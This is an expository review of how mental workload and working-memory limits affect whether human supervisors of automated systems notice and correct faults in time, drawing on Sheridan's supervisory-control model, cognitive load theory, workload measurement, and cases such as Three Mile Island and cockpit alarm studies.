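# Cognitive load and the reliability of human intervention in supervisory control

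## Supervisory control, workload and what a reliable intervention requires

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which automation runs a process and a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do operators in power stations and chemical plants, drivers of partly automated cars and soldiers at air-defence consoles. More recently, people who approve and review the work of AI agents have taken on a similar role. In all these jobs, designers rely on the person to notice when the automation goes wrong and correct it in time. How reliably the person can do this depends a good deal on how much they have to think about at once.

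An intervention here means an action by the supervisor that stops, corrects or replaces what the automation is doing. Intervention reliability is the probability that the supervisor completes the right intervention in the time available.

### From controlling to supervising

In manual control, a person works inside the control loop. A driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel, sees the effect and turns it again, many times a minute. Under supervisory control, a computer does this through its own sensors and actuators, and the person deals mostly with the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the name to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back a summary, which leaves things out. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that the supervisor of a complex system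 cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and may be unable to take in all the relevant facts even when they are available.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, split the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning what the automation should do, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when automatic control is inadequate, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, intervention leads to new instructions more slowly, and learning takes longest to affect the next plan. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a separate task of detecting that the automation has failed or finished, and *Automation*, a short essay by Sheridan, puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. These longer lists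 are more useful for judging reliability, because a supervisor who never finds the fault needs different help from one who finds it but cannot diagnose it.

The simplest case in Sheridan and Hennessy's report is a lift attendant. The doors close automatically, but the attendant presses the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming. A nuclear power plant divides work between automation and people in a similar way, on a larger scale. When conditions become extremely abnormal, electronic triggers start the emergency systems, which insert neutron-absorbing rods and inject coolant at high pressure, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. The reasoning was that people would handle non-routine situations better because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria for all of them. This judgement concerned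 the automation of 1984, but the division of labour it produced is still common.

*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) described normal supervision as essentially a search task, in which the operator scans many readings to check that each is within tolerance and otherwise does very little. When a reading goes out of tolerance, the operator has to become an active controller again, as when an autopilot fails and the pilot goes back to stick and throttle. The operator must therefore learn enough about the system's state during hours of watching to control it in an emergency. This difficulty is one of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later called the ironies of automation.

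### Four steps and a deadline

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Nearly the same division underlies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method published in 2022 for estimating how often people fail at tasks in nuclear plants. (It has a fifth element, coordination between teams, which matters only where more than one team is involved.)

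Each step presupposes the ones before it. An analyst who uses the method estimates the chance of a misunderstanding on the assumption that the crew has picked up the right cues, and the chance of a wrong decision on the assumption that the crew has understood. The probabilities of success then multiply:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(decide rightly, having understood) × P(act correctly, having decided)

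If each of the four steps succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole intervention succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. At 0.85 per step, the result is about 0.52, so a supervisor who looks competent at every step can fail almost half the time. Reaching 0.99 overall would require about 0.9975 per step. The steps need not be independent for this multiplication to hold, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Strong steps cannot make up for a weak one. Three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 give about 0.58.

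In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators knew something was wrong and intervened, but they misunderstood the fault and made it worse. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan recount in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* how a relief valve stuck open and drained coolant from the reactor. No indicator showed that the valve was open, and no instrument showed the coolant level in the core, so the operators inferred from a different gauge that the level was acceptable.

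The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because people catch their own mistakes. Moray reported growing evidence that operators of complex systems slip quite often but are very good at spotting and correcting slips before the system shows any effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method lets the analyst account for such recovery. If supervisors caught and repaired half their errors at every step, 0.81 would rise to about 0.90 and 0.52 to about 0.73, although the repairs would take time.

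The Commission's method treats running out of time as a separate failure, whose probability is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Overall success is the chance of getting all the steps right multiplied by the chance of having enough time. With four steps that each have a 0.95 chance of success, a one-in-ten chance of running late lowers overall success from 0.81 to 0.73. The method assumes a normal working pace when estimating the chance of running late, and counts mistakes caused by hurrying as failures in the steps. A tight deadline can therefore reduce both the chance of having enough time and the chance of getting the steps right.

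The Patriot air-defence missile has an automatic mode in which the computer's decision to fire stands unless the operator vetoes it. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, which they judged too short for an operator to deal with the radar's known false targets and also check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over an automated vehicle. That figure will not carry over directly to air defence, but an operator who needed 27 seconds to reorient would miss a 15-second deadline however sound their judgement was.

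### Taskload, mental workload and situation awareness

Taskload is the set of demands that an observer can count from outside, such as events, alarms or vehicles per unit of time. Mental workload is how much of a person's limited capacity the taskload takes up, so it differs between a trainee and a veteran air traffic controller who each have twelve aircraft in their sector. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (2019) found no consensus on a definition, but under the one it describes as widely accepted, workload depends on outside support and past experience as well as on the task. Training or a better display can therefore lower the workload even if the number of aircraft, and so the taskload, stays the same.

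Cognitive load, a related term from research on teaching, is the demand on working memory, the small, short-lived store in which people hold and combine information while they think. Cognitive load theory divides this demand into three parts, due to the problem itself, its presentation and the effort of learning. Mental workload is broader because it also includes factors such as time pressure. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm unless they treat either one as interchangeable with taskload.

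The knowledge a supervisor needs when intervening is usually called situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (2026) lists as perception, comprehension and projection. An operator might perceive that the water level in a tank is falling, comprehend that the cause is a leak and not a faulty gauge, and project that the tank will be empty in twenty minutes. Perception and comprehension correspond closely to noticing and understanding, but projection adds an idea of how much time is left, which the four steps leave out. Moray made a similar point with a remark from earlier work that operators want to know a system's present state mainly to predict what it is about to do.

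Researchers disagree about what situation awareness is. *'Situation awareness' in midwifery practice* (2026) found theorists divided over whether it is a state of knowledge or the process of acquiring it, and *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research* (2025) describes a further dispute over whether it belongs to one person or to a whole system of people and equipment. The older definition, knowledge in one person's head, is good enough for a single supervisor working against a deadline. Measuring that knowledge is harder. In one technique, researchers stop a simulation and ask the operator what was going on. Cummings and colleagues note the concern that the stops disrupt the task and that people who expect questions behave differently. They add that operators' ratings of their own awareness reveal more about how they judge themselves than about what they know.

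### Measuring workload, and why the measures disagree

The most familiar measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. The researcher combines the six ratings into one score. The questionnaire costs almost nothing. *Dual Frequency Head Maps* lists the drawbacks: people answer from memory, they may give the answer they think the researcher expects, and nobody can fill in a form every few seconds. In a dull task, the questions may also make the person more alert. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* points out that novices may report a low load because they have not yet grasped how difficult their situation is.

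*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) found that, in a display-monitoring simulation, people with higher NASA-TLX scores understood the situation less accurately. The scores accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, and it cannot show whether overload impaired people's understanding or losing track of the situation made the work feel harder.

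A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter asks people to press a button whenever a light comes on while they do their main job, and slower presses suggest that the job leaves less spare capacity. But pressing the button adds work, which makes the method awkward to use in a real control room. Busy time, called utilization when expressed as a share of the shift, is easier to collect and has a true zero. However, easy and desperate minutes count the same, and an operator who sits still and thinks hard about a puzzling reading may look idle.

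Heart, eye and brain activity can be measured continuously without interrupting the person. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* counted 78 physiological measures in 91 studies. Heart, eye and brain-wave measures detected changes in workload in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, and none worked in every situation. These measures also respond to things other than mental workload. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* gives an example in which heart rate rose because participants were squatting. In a simulation described in the review of clinical medicine, a participant's heart rate rose during the normal phase, in anticipation of trouble, and fell once the trouble began. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, but *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) reports an experiment with the video game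 Pong in which they widened most at moderate difficulty, so a smaller pupil could mean that the game was either too easy or too hard.

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, tested whether these instruments all measure one underlying quantity. If they do, their results should rise and fall together, even if each instrument is imprecise. The study recorded brain activity, heart signals, eye movements and ratings from 150 people in a simulation of unmanned ground vehicles. The individual measures were reliable, and several distinguished harder scenarios from easier ones, but no general workload factor emerged.

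The gap between workload ratings and performance is a bigger problem for predicting failed interventions. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) compared NASA-TLX scores with ten performance measures from demanding attention tasks. Higher overall workload ratings correlated with worse performance on only four of the ten, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. In simulated driving with 173 people, rated workload had almost no correlation (0.02) with how fast they responded to a hazard. People's ratings of their own performance correlated with their actual results on seven of the ten measures, but not in the driving simulation.

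Effort is part of the explanation. When a task gets harder, people try harder, and for a while their performance holds steady as the load increases. Performance is near its ceiling on very easy tasks and near its floor on impossible ones, so it should move with workload only on tasks between those extremes. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, added two reasons from three experiments. Workload ratings depend heavily on how many tasks a person is doing at once, and they are less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks for the same mental resources. Two screens that both need reading may therefore hurt a supervisor's performance more than the supervisor's ratings would suggest. Anything that induces people to invest more effort also tends to improve performance and raise the ratings together, whereas a manager reading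 the ratings would assume that higher ratings meant worse performance.

Good routine performance is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor could cope with an emergency. The supervisor may already be using most of their capacity to maintain that performance, and a secondary task would be more likely to reveal this than the output figures would.

Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, concluded that no single reliable and valid framework for measuring workload yet exists. Some practitioners combine measures instead, and *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) recommends using heart measures with questionnaires in real workplaces. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock also accept the more pragmatic approach of using whichever measure predicts the outcome of interest, without making claims about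 what it represents. They note that agreement between measures may be better when researchers follow the same person over time than when they compare different people. A rise in one operator's ratings during a shift may therefore be worth acting on, even if comparing that operator's score with a colleague's is a poor way to predict which of them would miss the next fault.

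## Working memory limits and badly organised information

A workload rating can show that a job is hard, but not why. Cognitive load theory offers an explanation. The Australian educational psychologist John Sweller developed it in the 1980s to explain why some ways of teaching fail. According to the theory, difficulty depends on how many pieces of information a person has to keep in mind at once. That number depends on the problem, the layout of the information and what the person already knows.

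### Elements, schemas and two kinds of load

Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, traced the theory to a puzzle experiment from 1982. University students had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. The solution was always to alternate the two moves until the target number came up. Nearly all the students solved the problems, but very few noticed the rule. Sweller's explanation was that they kept comparing the current number with the target and looking for a move that would reduce the gap, a strategy called means-ends analysis. He argued that keeping track of the current number, the target and the possible moves left no working memory for learning the pattern. He published a computer model of this argument in 1988, in the paper that first set out the theory in full.

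Working memory holds very little. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites the two usual estimates, about seven units of information from the psychologist George Miller and about four from later work by Nelson Cowan. But a unit can contain a great deal if the person has learned to treat it as one thing. A fluent reader takes in a long word at a glance, while someone still learning the alphabet has to deal with each letter. Such a learned pattern is called a schema, and the limits on working memory hardly apply to information retrieved from long-term memory as a schema. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, credit much of this idea to Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, which found that players' memory for board positions, and for the best move in each, could account for their skill.

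Cognitive load theory measures complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information that a person must consider together because each bears on the others. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is laborious, but element interactivity is low because a person can learn the symbol for chlorine without thinking about sodium. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) counts 28 interacting elements for a novice solving the equation a/b = c for a, including the symbols, the operations and the reasons for each step. It counts only one for someone who knows the procedure by heart.

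Intrinsic load is the working-memory demand of the problem itself, for a person with a given level of knowledge. Extraneous load comes from how the information is presented. Sweller's group found a clear case of extraneous load when they gave students worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. The examples helped in algebra but at first did not help in geometry, where students had to read a statement about angle ABC, find the angle on a separate diagram and combine the two in their heads. The theory calls this problem split attention. Once the researchers wrote the statements on the diagram, the examples helped in geometry too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a geometry example of this kind involves about eight elements when the text and diagram are separate, and as few as two when the steps are printed on the diagram.

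Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018), in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, treat the two loads as additive:

total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load

If the load from the problem itself and the load from how the information is presented together exceed what working memory can hold, the person has to drop something. A designer can reduce the load from presentation by changing how the information is presented. The load from the problem changes only if the problem changes or the person learns more.

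### Counting the elements in a falling tank level

The same kind of count works for a supervisor's problem. Suppose an operator sees the reading on a tank's level gauge falling and has to find out whether the tank is leaking or the gauge is faulty. The tank holds 10 cubic metres when full. The gauge read 75 per cent five minutes ago and reads 60 per cent now. The meters show 0.5 cubic metres a minute flowing in and the same amount flowing out through the normal outlet. A backup gauge also reads 60 per cent.

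An operator who has never met this pattern needs the five readings (two from the main gauge, one from the backup and two from the flow meters) and the capacity of the tank. From these, the operator has to work out five more things:

- the level is falling by 3 percentage points a minute;
- in this tank, that is 0.3 cubic metres a minute;
- the measured flows cancel out;
- they therefore cannot explain the loss;
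- the two gauges agree, so a faulty gauge is unlikely.

That makes eleven elements, which indicate a leak. If the earlier reading, the two flows and the backup gauge are all in different places, finding them adds four more.

| What the operator has | Elements to combine |
|---|---|
| Readings on separate screens, no schema | 15 |
| The same readings side by side, no schema | 11 |
| One display with the falling level, the unexplained loss and the agreement of the gauges | 3 |
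| A schema for this pattern | 1 |

Another analyst might divide the steps differently and count 13 or 18 for the first row. Chen and colleagues say such counts are only estimates, because nobody can measure precisely what a person already knows, and that small differences between counts are unlikely to show up in results. If so, moving the readings together might bring little measurable benefit, but a display that also does the arithmetic should bring a clear one.

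The operator can avoid holding all 15 elements in mind at once by working in stages and writing down intermediate results, which Chen and colleagues accept as a way of relieving working memory. But unlike an algebra problem, the tank changes while the operator writes. After two minutes of arithmetic, the level has fallen to 54 per cent, and the operator has 18 minutes left before the tank is empty instead of 20.

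The figure for the expert also needs some care, because a schema lets the operator recognise a leak from the combination of readings, but the operator still has to look at them. If the readings are on four screens, an expert also has to visit all four, but probably knows which ones they are.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar inference about a stuck relief valve in 1979, where a misleading indicator also contributed. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the control system was commanding the valve to open, not the valve's position. When the command ended, the lamp went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

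An operator could have found the fault from one element if there had been an indicator of the valve's actual position. Without one, an operator had to doubt the lamp and infer the valve's position from other evidence, such as the temperature in the pipe downstream and the falling pressure in the reactor. Each of those readings could have had another explanation. The gauge the operators used to judge the coolant level was also misleading, so they had to reconcile conflicting readings as well as combine them.

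Cognitive load theory accounts for part of this. The panel made operators infer a simple fact from many interacting elements when they already had a great deal else to think about. But the lamp was easy to read, and even an operator with spare working memory could have believed it. Counting elements measures how hard a display is to use, not whether it is accurate, so a designer who aimed only to minimise the count might have accepted that lamp.

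### Seven screens in an energy control room

*Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) studied real operators at the Australian Energy Market Operator's control room in Brisbane. The room oversees the electricity networks of Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania, and each operator has a desk with seven screens. Failures on such networks can spread very fast. In September 2016, the whole state of South Australia lost power 90 seconds after bad weather damaged a line.

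Three operators took part, with less than one year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience. The researchers followed the first two through five training sessions, in which the operators dealt with a separation of two networks, a cyberattack and a bushfire. They followed the newest and the most experienced operators through four sessions of live work. The researchers recorded heart rate variability, which tends to fall as load rises, and asked the operators to rate eight kinds of mental demand from 0 to 100. One operator in each session wore eye-tracking glasses.

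The bushfire exercise was the hardest. The operator with 15 years of experience rated the load at 31 during routine work, 80 when reports of fire came in and 100 when the first power line failed. The rating stayed at 100 throughout the second session, and the operator said they could not do all the required tasks. The eye-tracking data suggest that having to move between screens was part of the reason. At the start of that session, the operator spent about 40 per cent of the time looking at a written procedure on one screen and frequently turned to the others to carry it out. When the second line failed, the work involved up to five applications, some on distant screens.

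During live work with no unexpected events, by contrast, the most experienced operator looked at a single screen about half the time, and the operators had arranged their applications to suit that kind of work. The layout was therefore least suitable for the most demanding problems. The emergency procedures were ordinary text documents in repositories of hundreds, and operators had to search for the right one by hand. An application they needed for urgent changes had small type, responded slowly and did not ask for confirmation, so they had to take extra care with it. Operators in the Brisbane room and its partner room near Sydney spent much of their conversation describing what they were doing, because they could not easily see each other's work.

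These observations fit the theory well, but they cannot show how much of the load came from the layout. Afzal and colleagues did not try a different arrangement of screens or count operators' errors. The operators' ratings also disagreed with their heart data. When the fire reports arrived, the rating from the operator with 15 years' experience more than doubled, but the heart data suggested falling stress. Later in the same session, the newest operator's rating dropped from 45 to 10 while the heart data suggested rising stress, perhaps because this operator was mostly watching others handle a worsening situation. After the discovery of the cyberattack, one operator's rating fell from 71 to 15 and the other's rose from 59 to 81. The two had different tasks, so their ratings are weak evidence of how hard the event itself was.

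Two earlier results that Afzal and colleagues cite come closer to linking load with performance. In a process-industry experiment, people who managed a disturbance successfully moved their gaze less while responding than people who failed, though the two groups' gaze had been similar during normal operation. This could mean that scattered looking leads to failure, or that people who have understood a fault know where to look. In the other result, operators of local electricity networks who made better use of familiar cues showed a smaller rise in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, a sign of less mental effort. This is roughly what one would expect if schemas reduce load in control rooms as they do in classrooms.

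### How far a theory of learning applies to operators

Sweller's puzzle experiment is awkward evidence for claims about failed interventions, because heavy load stopped the students learning the rule but not solving the problems. In *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish cognitive load theory, which is mainly about learning and the growth of schemas, from research on mental workload, which is mainly about performance and strain. They still argue that the theory applies to software interfaces, and they cite attention split between screens or windows as a common source of extraneous load.

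The case for applying the theory to supervisors is strongest for unfamiliar faults. A supervisor with no schema for a fault has to search for an explanation much as the students searched for a move, with the same small working memory and also a deadline. For a fault that the supervisor has handled many times, the theory predicts little load and is of little further use. The puzzle result also suggests that someone who gets through an emergency by trial and error may learn very little from it, even though learning from experience is one of the supervisor's five tasks in Sheridan's account.

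Some of the theory's advice for students does not suit supervisors, who need some duplicate information. The theory recommends removing redundant information because learners waste effort reconciling two sources that give the same information. The backup gauge on the tank is redundant in this sense as long as both gauges work, but it is also the only reading in the example that distinguishes a leak from a faulty gauge. Similarly, a second, independent indication of the valve's position would have shown that the lamp at Three Mile Island was misleading.

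Other things besides the number of elements make a problem hard. In *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, de Jong (2009) describes an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Children found it considerably harder to reach an end state with disks on every peg than one with all the disks on a single peg, although both took the same number of moves. He also cites a review in which conflicting information and uncertain relations between elements added to difficulty. An operator reading two gauges has much more to think about when they disagree than when they agree, even though the number of elements is the same.

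Even the division between intrinsic and extraneous load becomes unclear in a control room. A display that calculates the unexplained loss from the tank removes several elements. These could be called extraneous, because a better display removed them, or intrinsic, because working out the loss was part of the diagnosis, which the display now does. De Jong notes that it is not always clear which features of a presentation are extraneous. He adds that putting everything in one place can make a display unreadable, in which case separate displays are better.

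The longest dispute is over a third kind, germane load, which was supposed to be the effort of learning itself. Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas added it to the other two in 1998. They assumed that it would take up whatever capacity a better presentation freed, so total load should stay the same, but in many experiments the total fell. Sweller and colleagues therefore redefined germane load as the share of working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load, so it no longer adds to the total. Slava Kalyuga, quoted by Kirschner and colleagues, had argued that the original concept was indistinguishable from intrinsic load and could be dropped. Little is lost by leaving germane load out here, because an operator in an emergency is trying to fix a fault, not to build schemas.

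The dispute exposed a more serious weakness. Debue and van de Leemput (2014), in *What does germane load mean?*, explain the charge that nobody can refute the theory without a reliable measure of each load. A researcher can attribute a fall in performance to higher extraneous load, and an improvement to better presentation that freed capacity for germane load. De Jong describes a study that shows the problem, in which people learned to find faults in a distillery. Varied practice helped them with new faults, as the theory's supporters expected. But their ratings of mental load did not rise, although supporters had explained the benefit in earlier work by a rise in load.

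Attempts to measure the loads separately have had mixed results. Debue and van de Leemput report that one three-question scale could not distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load, while a later ten-question scale, tried with students in statistics lectures, did separate all three. Both scales depend on people's ability to judge the source of their own difficulty. *The Evolution of Cognitive Load Theory* (2019) concluded that it was still unclear whether the loads are independent and whether they can be added to get a total. The equation above is therefore safer as a way of thinking about load than as a formula, and it can't be used to calculate how many elements of capacity an operator has left.

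One prediction from the equation does have experimental support. A poor layout should do little harm when intrinsic load is low, because the total stays within capacity, but much more when intrinsic load is high. Chen and colleagues summarise four 1994 experiments by Sweller and Paul Chandler in which people learned to use computer programs. Split attention and redundant information had large effects when the material had high element interactivity, and no effect when it was low. A company that tests a new alarm screen or process display only on easy faults could therefore conclude that the layout makes no difference.

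Other criticism concerns the theory's teaching guidelines. *Revisiting cognitive load theory* cites evidence that, contrary to those guidelines, learners can benefit from struggling with a problem before anyone explains it and from practising recall of complex material. This evidence is relevant to training supervisors, but it does not weaken the case against scattered readings.

### Busy time, task switching and separate resources

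An operator may also have to deal with several problems at once, and a count of the elements in one diagnosis does not cover that. Mark Neerincx, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, built a model for this situation. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, describes load by three factors:

- the percentage of time for which the operator is occupied;
- the level of information processing;
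- the number of switches between sets of tasks.

The second factor uses Jens Rasmussen's scheme. Skilled actions run almost automatically, rule-based actions follow a known procedure, and knowledge-based actions require the person to analyse a new situation and plan a response. Only the last kind makes heavy demands on working memory. The third factor is how often the operator has to leave one goal, with the knowledge and equipment that go with it, and take up another. Neerincx pictures the three factors as the sides of a cube and looks for regions where performance suffers. The operator is overloaded when all three are high, which can happen at any moment. A busy operator who often has to switch goals is also at risk of cognitive lock-up, which means staying with one task when another has become more urgent.

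Neerincx and colleagues applied the model to the control centre of a new Dutch air-defence frigate before the ship was in service. They drew up about 40 scenarios and analysed two in detail: a galley fire in harbour and severe damage in wartime. Naval experts estimated how long each action would take and what level of processing it needed. The analysis found problems with task switching and level of processing, even though nobody would be occupied for more than 70 per cent of the time and the customary limit is 70 to 80 per cent. In the wartime scenario, one manager would have to switch tasks about once every 67 seconds. One operator would have to switch every 20 seconds for five minutes, almost always to a task that needed fresh analysis. Neerincx expected this operator to fail and to hold up the rest of the crew.

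These figures were forecasts from expert estimates, and nobody observed a crew failing in this way. The model has some experimental support. Using a full-scale simulator of a navy frigate's control centre, Neerincx's group found that performance fell substantially in the model's problem regions. In a separate evaluation with 57 naval cadets, a prototype ship's-bridge display with built-in support, including help with alarms, procedures and priorities, improved performance substantially, especially under high load. The cadets did not start following bad advice automatically. The boundaries of the problem regions must still be established separately for each kind of work, so the frigate figures cannot be used to set a limit on switching in a chemical plant, for example.

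A scenario that Neerincx used to design this display shows how his model and cognitive load theory complement each other. A short circuit in a cooling pump starts a fire in a ship's engine room, but no sensor detects the short circuit. The fire alarm sounds nine minutes later, a high-temperature alarm follows after three more minutes, and the engine shuts down two minutes after that. An operator who treats the fire and the shutdown as separate tasks has to keep switching between them, while one who suspects a single cause has to hold the alarms in mind together and relate them to the layout of the cooling system. Neerincx's second and third factors account for the analysis and the switching, but element interactivity is needed to account for how many facts the operator must combine to find the pump.

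Multiple resource theory, by the American psychologist Christopher Wickens, concerns whether two tasks interfere with each other. As Afzal and colleagues summarise it, people have partly separate mental resources for perceiving and thinking versus responding, for seeing versus hearing, and for spatial versus verbal material. Tasks that use the same resource interfere with each other much more than tasks that use different ones. In one simulator study, drivers did better with spoken route directions than with directions on a screen, because driving already occupied their eyes. Neerincx thought that Wickens's model did not sufficiently address how demands change from moment to moment in a naval command centre.

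Cognitive load theory, multiple resource theory and Neerincx's model make different predictions about the same control room. If an operator has to read two trivial, unrelated messages, cognitive load theory gives little reason to expect trouble, because the messages do not interact and the element count is therefore very low. Multiple resource theory predicts interference, because both messages are visual and verbal. If six simple faults with familiar procedures arrive in quick succession, Neerincx's model predicts difficulty from the switching alone. Only cognitive load theory predicts failure on a single unfamiliar fault with no second task and no switching. It is also the only one of the three in which a veteran and a trainee at the same screen can face element counts as far apart as 1 and 11.

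During the Brisbane exercises, one operator sometimes read a procedure aloud while others carried it out. Multiple resource theory and cognitive load theory both predict that this will help, the first because listeners can keep their eyes on the network, and the second because people can hold more information when part of it is spoken and part is visual. But Sweller also reports that the benefit reverses when the spoken material is long and complicated, because listeners cannot look back at what was said. Reading aloud should therefore work for short steps that the others can carry out at once, but they would do better with the page in front of them for a long passage with several conditions to remember.

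## How attention and behaviour change as load rises

One reason designers of cockpits and control rooms use sounds for urgent alarms is that a sound should get through to an operator whose eyes are busy. According to multiple resource theory, this is because hearing and seeing use partly separate resources. Yet people who are working hard sometimes fail to notice an alarm that is easily loud enough to hear, a failure researchers call inattentional deafness. Under heavy load, people also put in more effort, take shortcuts and leave less urgent jobs for later, so their results can look normal until something unexpected happens.

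### Failing to hear an alarm

*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* describes a simulator experiment in which 28 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the armed forces, each made two landings. An alarm sounded during both, once in an otherwise uneventful approach and once while the pilot was dealing with windshear, an abrupt change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. The alarm signalled a landing gear problem (Université Laval, *Des pilotes durs d'oreille*, 2014). All 28 pilots noticed it in calm conditions, but 11 (39.3 per cent) did not report it or respond properly during the windshear.

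Poor hearing cannot explain the missed alarms, because the same pilots heard the alarm on the other landing. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives two other common explanations. Pilots may distrust alarms that have often been false, or the noise may be so stressful that they try to silence it before working out what it means. General distrust should have affected both landings. Stress is harder to rule out, since windshear is stressful as well as demanding.

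Recent experience of the alarm seems to have helped. Only three of the 11 pilots who missed it had flown the calm landing first. The other eight first encountered it in the windshear, which is closer to the situation of a working pilot who has not heard a particular alarm for years.

Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, tested 13 pilots and student pilots in a real light aircraft. For about an hour, each pilot's headset played one of two chirps every two to five seconds. The pilot had to press a button on hearing the rarer one, which came about 180 times. Meanwhile an instructor kept the workload high with simulated engine failures, low-level circuits and a diversion to a grass airstrip that was hard to see from the air. The pilots caught 61.9 per cent of the rarer chirps on average, and individual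 results ranged from 34.8 to 84.3 per cent. The misses tended to come during more difficult manoeuvres.

Brain recordings from these flights suggest that misses start early in the brain's processing of the sound. Between about 120 and 230 milliseconds after a chirp, the timing of the brain's response was less consistent for missed chirps than for those the pilot detected. A pilot who heard the chirp normally and then chose not to press the button would probably not show a difference so soon.

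A miss rate of 38 per cent is still a poor estimate of how often pilots would miss real alarms. The chirps had no bearing on the flight, so the pilots had good reason to put flying first. Callan and colleagues also excluded five volunteers because of equipment failures, noisy recordings or too few misses, which may have raised the average miss rate. On the other hand, the pilots knew the chirps were coming and had practised responding to them, whereas a real alarm comes without notice.

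Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, tested whether cognitive or perceptual load makes people miss sounds. Twenty students guided aircraft along a corridor on a simulated radar screen, clicked on visual warnings beside other aircraft and pressed a button when they heard a high tone. They missed 28.8 per cent of the high tones when guiding one aircraft and 46.2 per cent when guiding two. Surrounding the corridor with 21 other aircraft instead of a handful did not change how many tones they missed.

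The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a session, so tiredness could explain some of the increase. The students' pupils were also smaller just before they missed a tone, which Causse and colleagues interpret as a momentary lapse of attention. Some misses may therefore have come from these lapses rather than from having too much to do.

Other evidence that a crowded display makes people miss sounds is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo* recounts an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, and only seven did during a harder one. Another team did not find the same effect in four experiments. How much a person has to think about seems to predict missed alarms better than how much is on the screen. This only partly fits multiple resource theory. Seeing and hearing may have their own resources, but noticing an alarm and planning a manoeuvre also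 seem to compete for a shared one.

### Narrowed attention and expectation

When the students in the radar experiment guided two aircraft instead of one, they were just as accurate but responded to fewer of the visual warnings at the sides. This tendency to concentrate on fewer sources of information as load rises is called attentional narrowing. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light while their aircraft slowly lost height, and it crashed.

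Narrowing attention is often sensible. A pilot in windshear should focus on flying the aircraft, and the students lost points for bad guidance but none for missing a tone. Narrowing is a problem for a supervisor because a new fault can appear anywhere, including in a part of the system that seemed safe to ignore a minute earlier.

Expectation also affects what people notice. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), a review of mathematical models of decision-making, describes an experiment in which novices and experts judged whether images showed healthy or diseased cells. When one kind of image became more common, both groups gave that answer more often, whatever the image showed, although the effect was weaker in experts. A supervisor sees almost only normal readings, so expecting a normal reading is nearly always right, but it also makes a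 rare fault easier to dismiss.

### Working harder, simplifying and postponing

The French ergonomist Jean-Claude Sperandio studied how air traffic controllers change their methods as traffic builds up. In *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, he argues that, for a given controller and task, some methods take less effort than others. As demand rises, controllers use the easier methods more and relax some of the standards they had set for themselves. With four aircraft, for example, a controller might plan an efficient route for each, but with ten might send them all along the same standard route. Because the method in turn affects the load, controllers can avoid sudden overload by changing methods.
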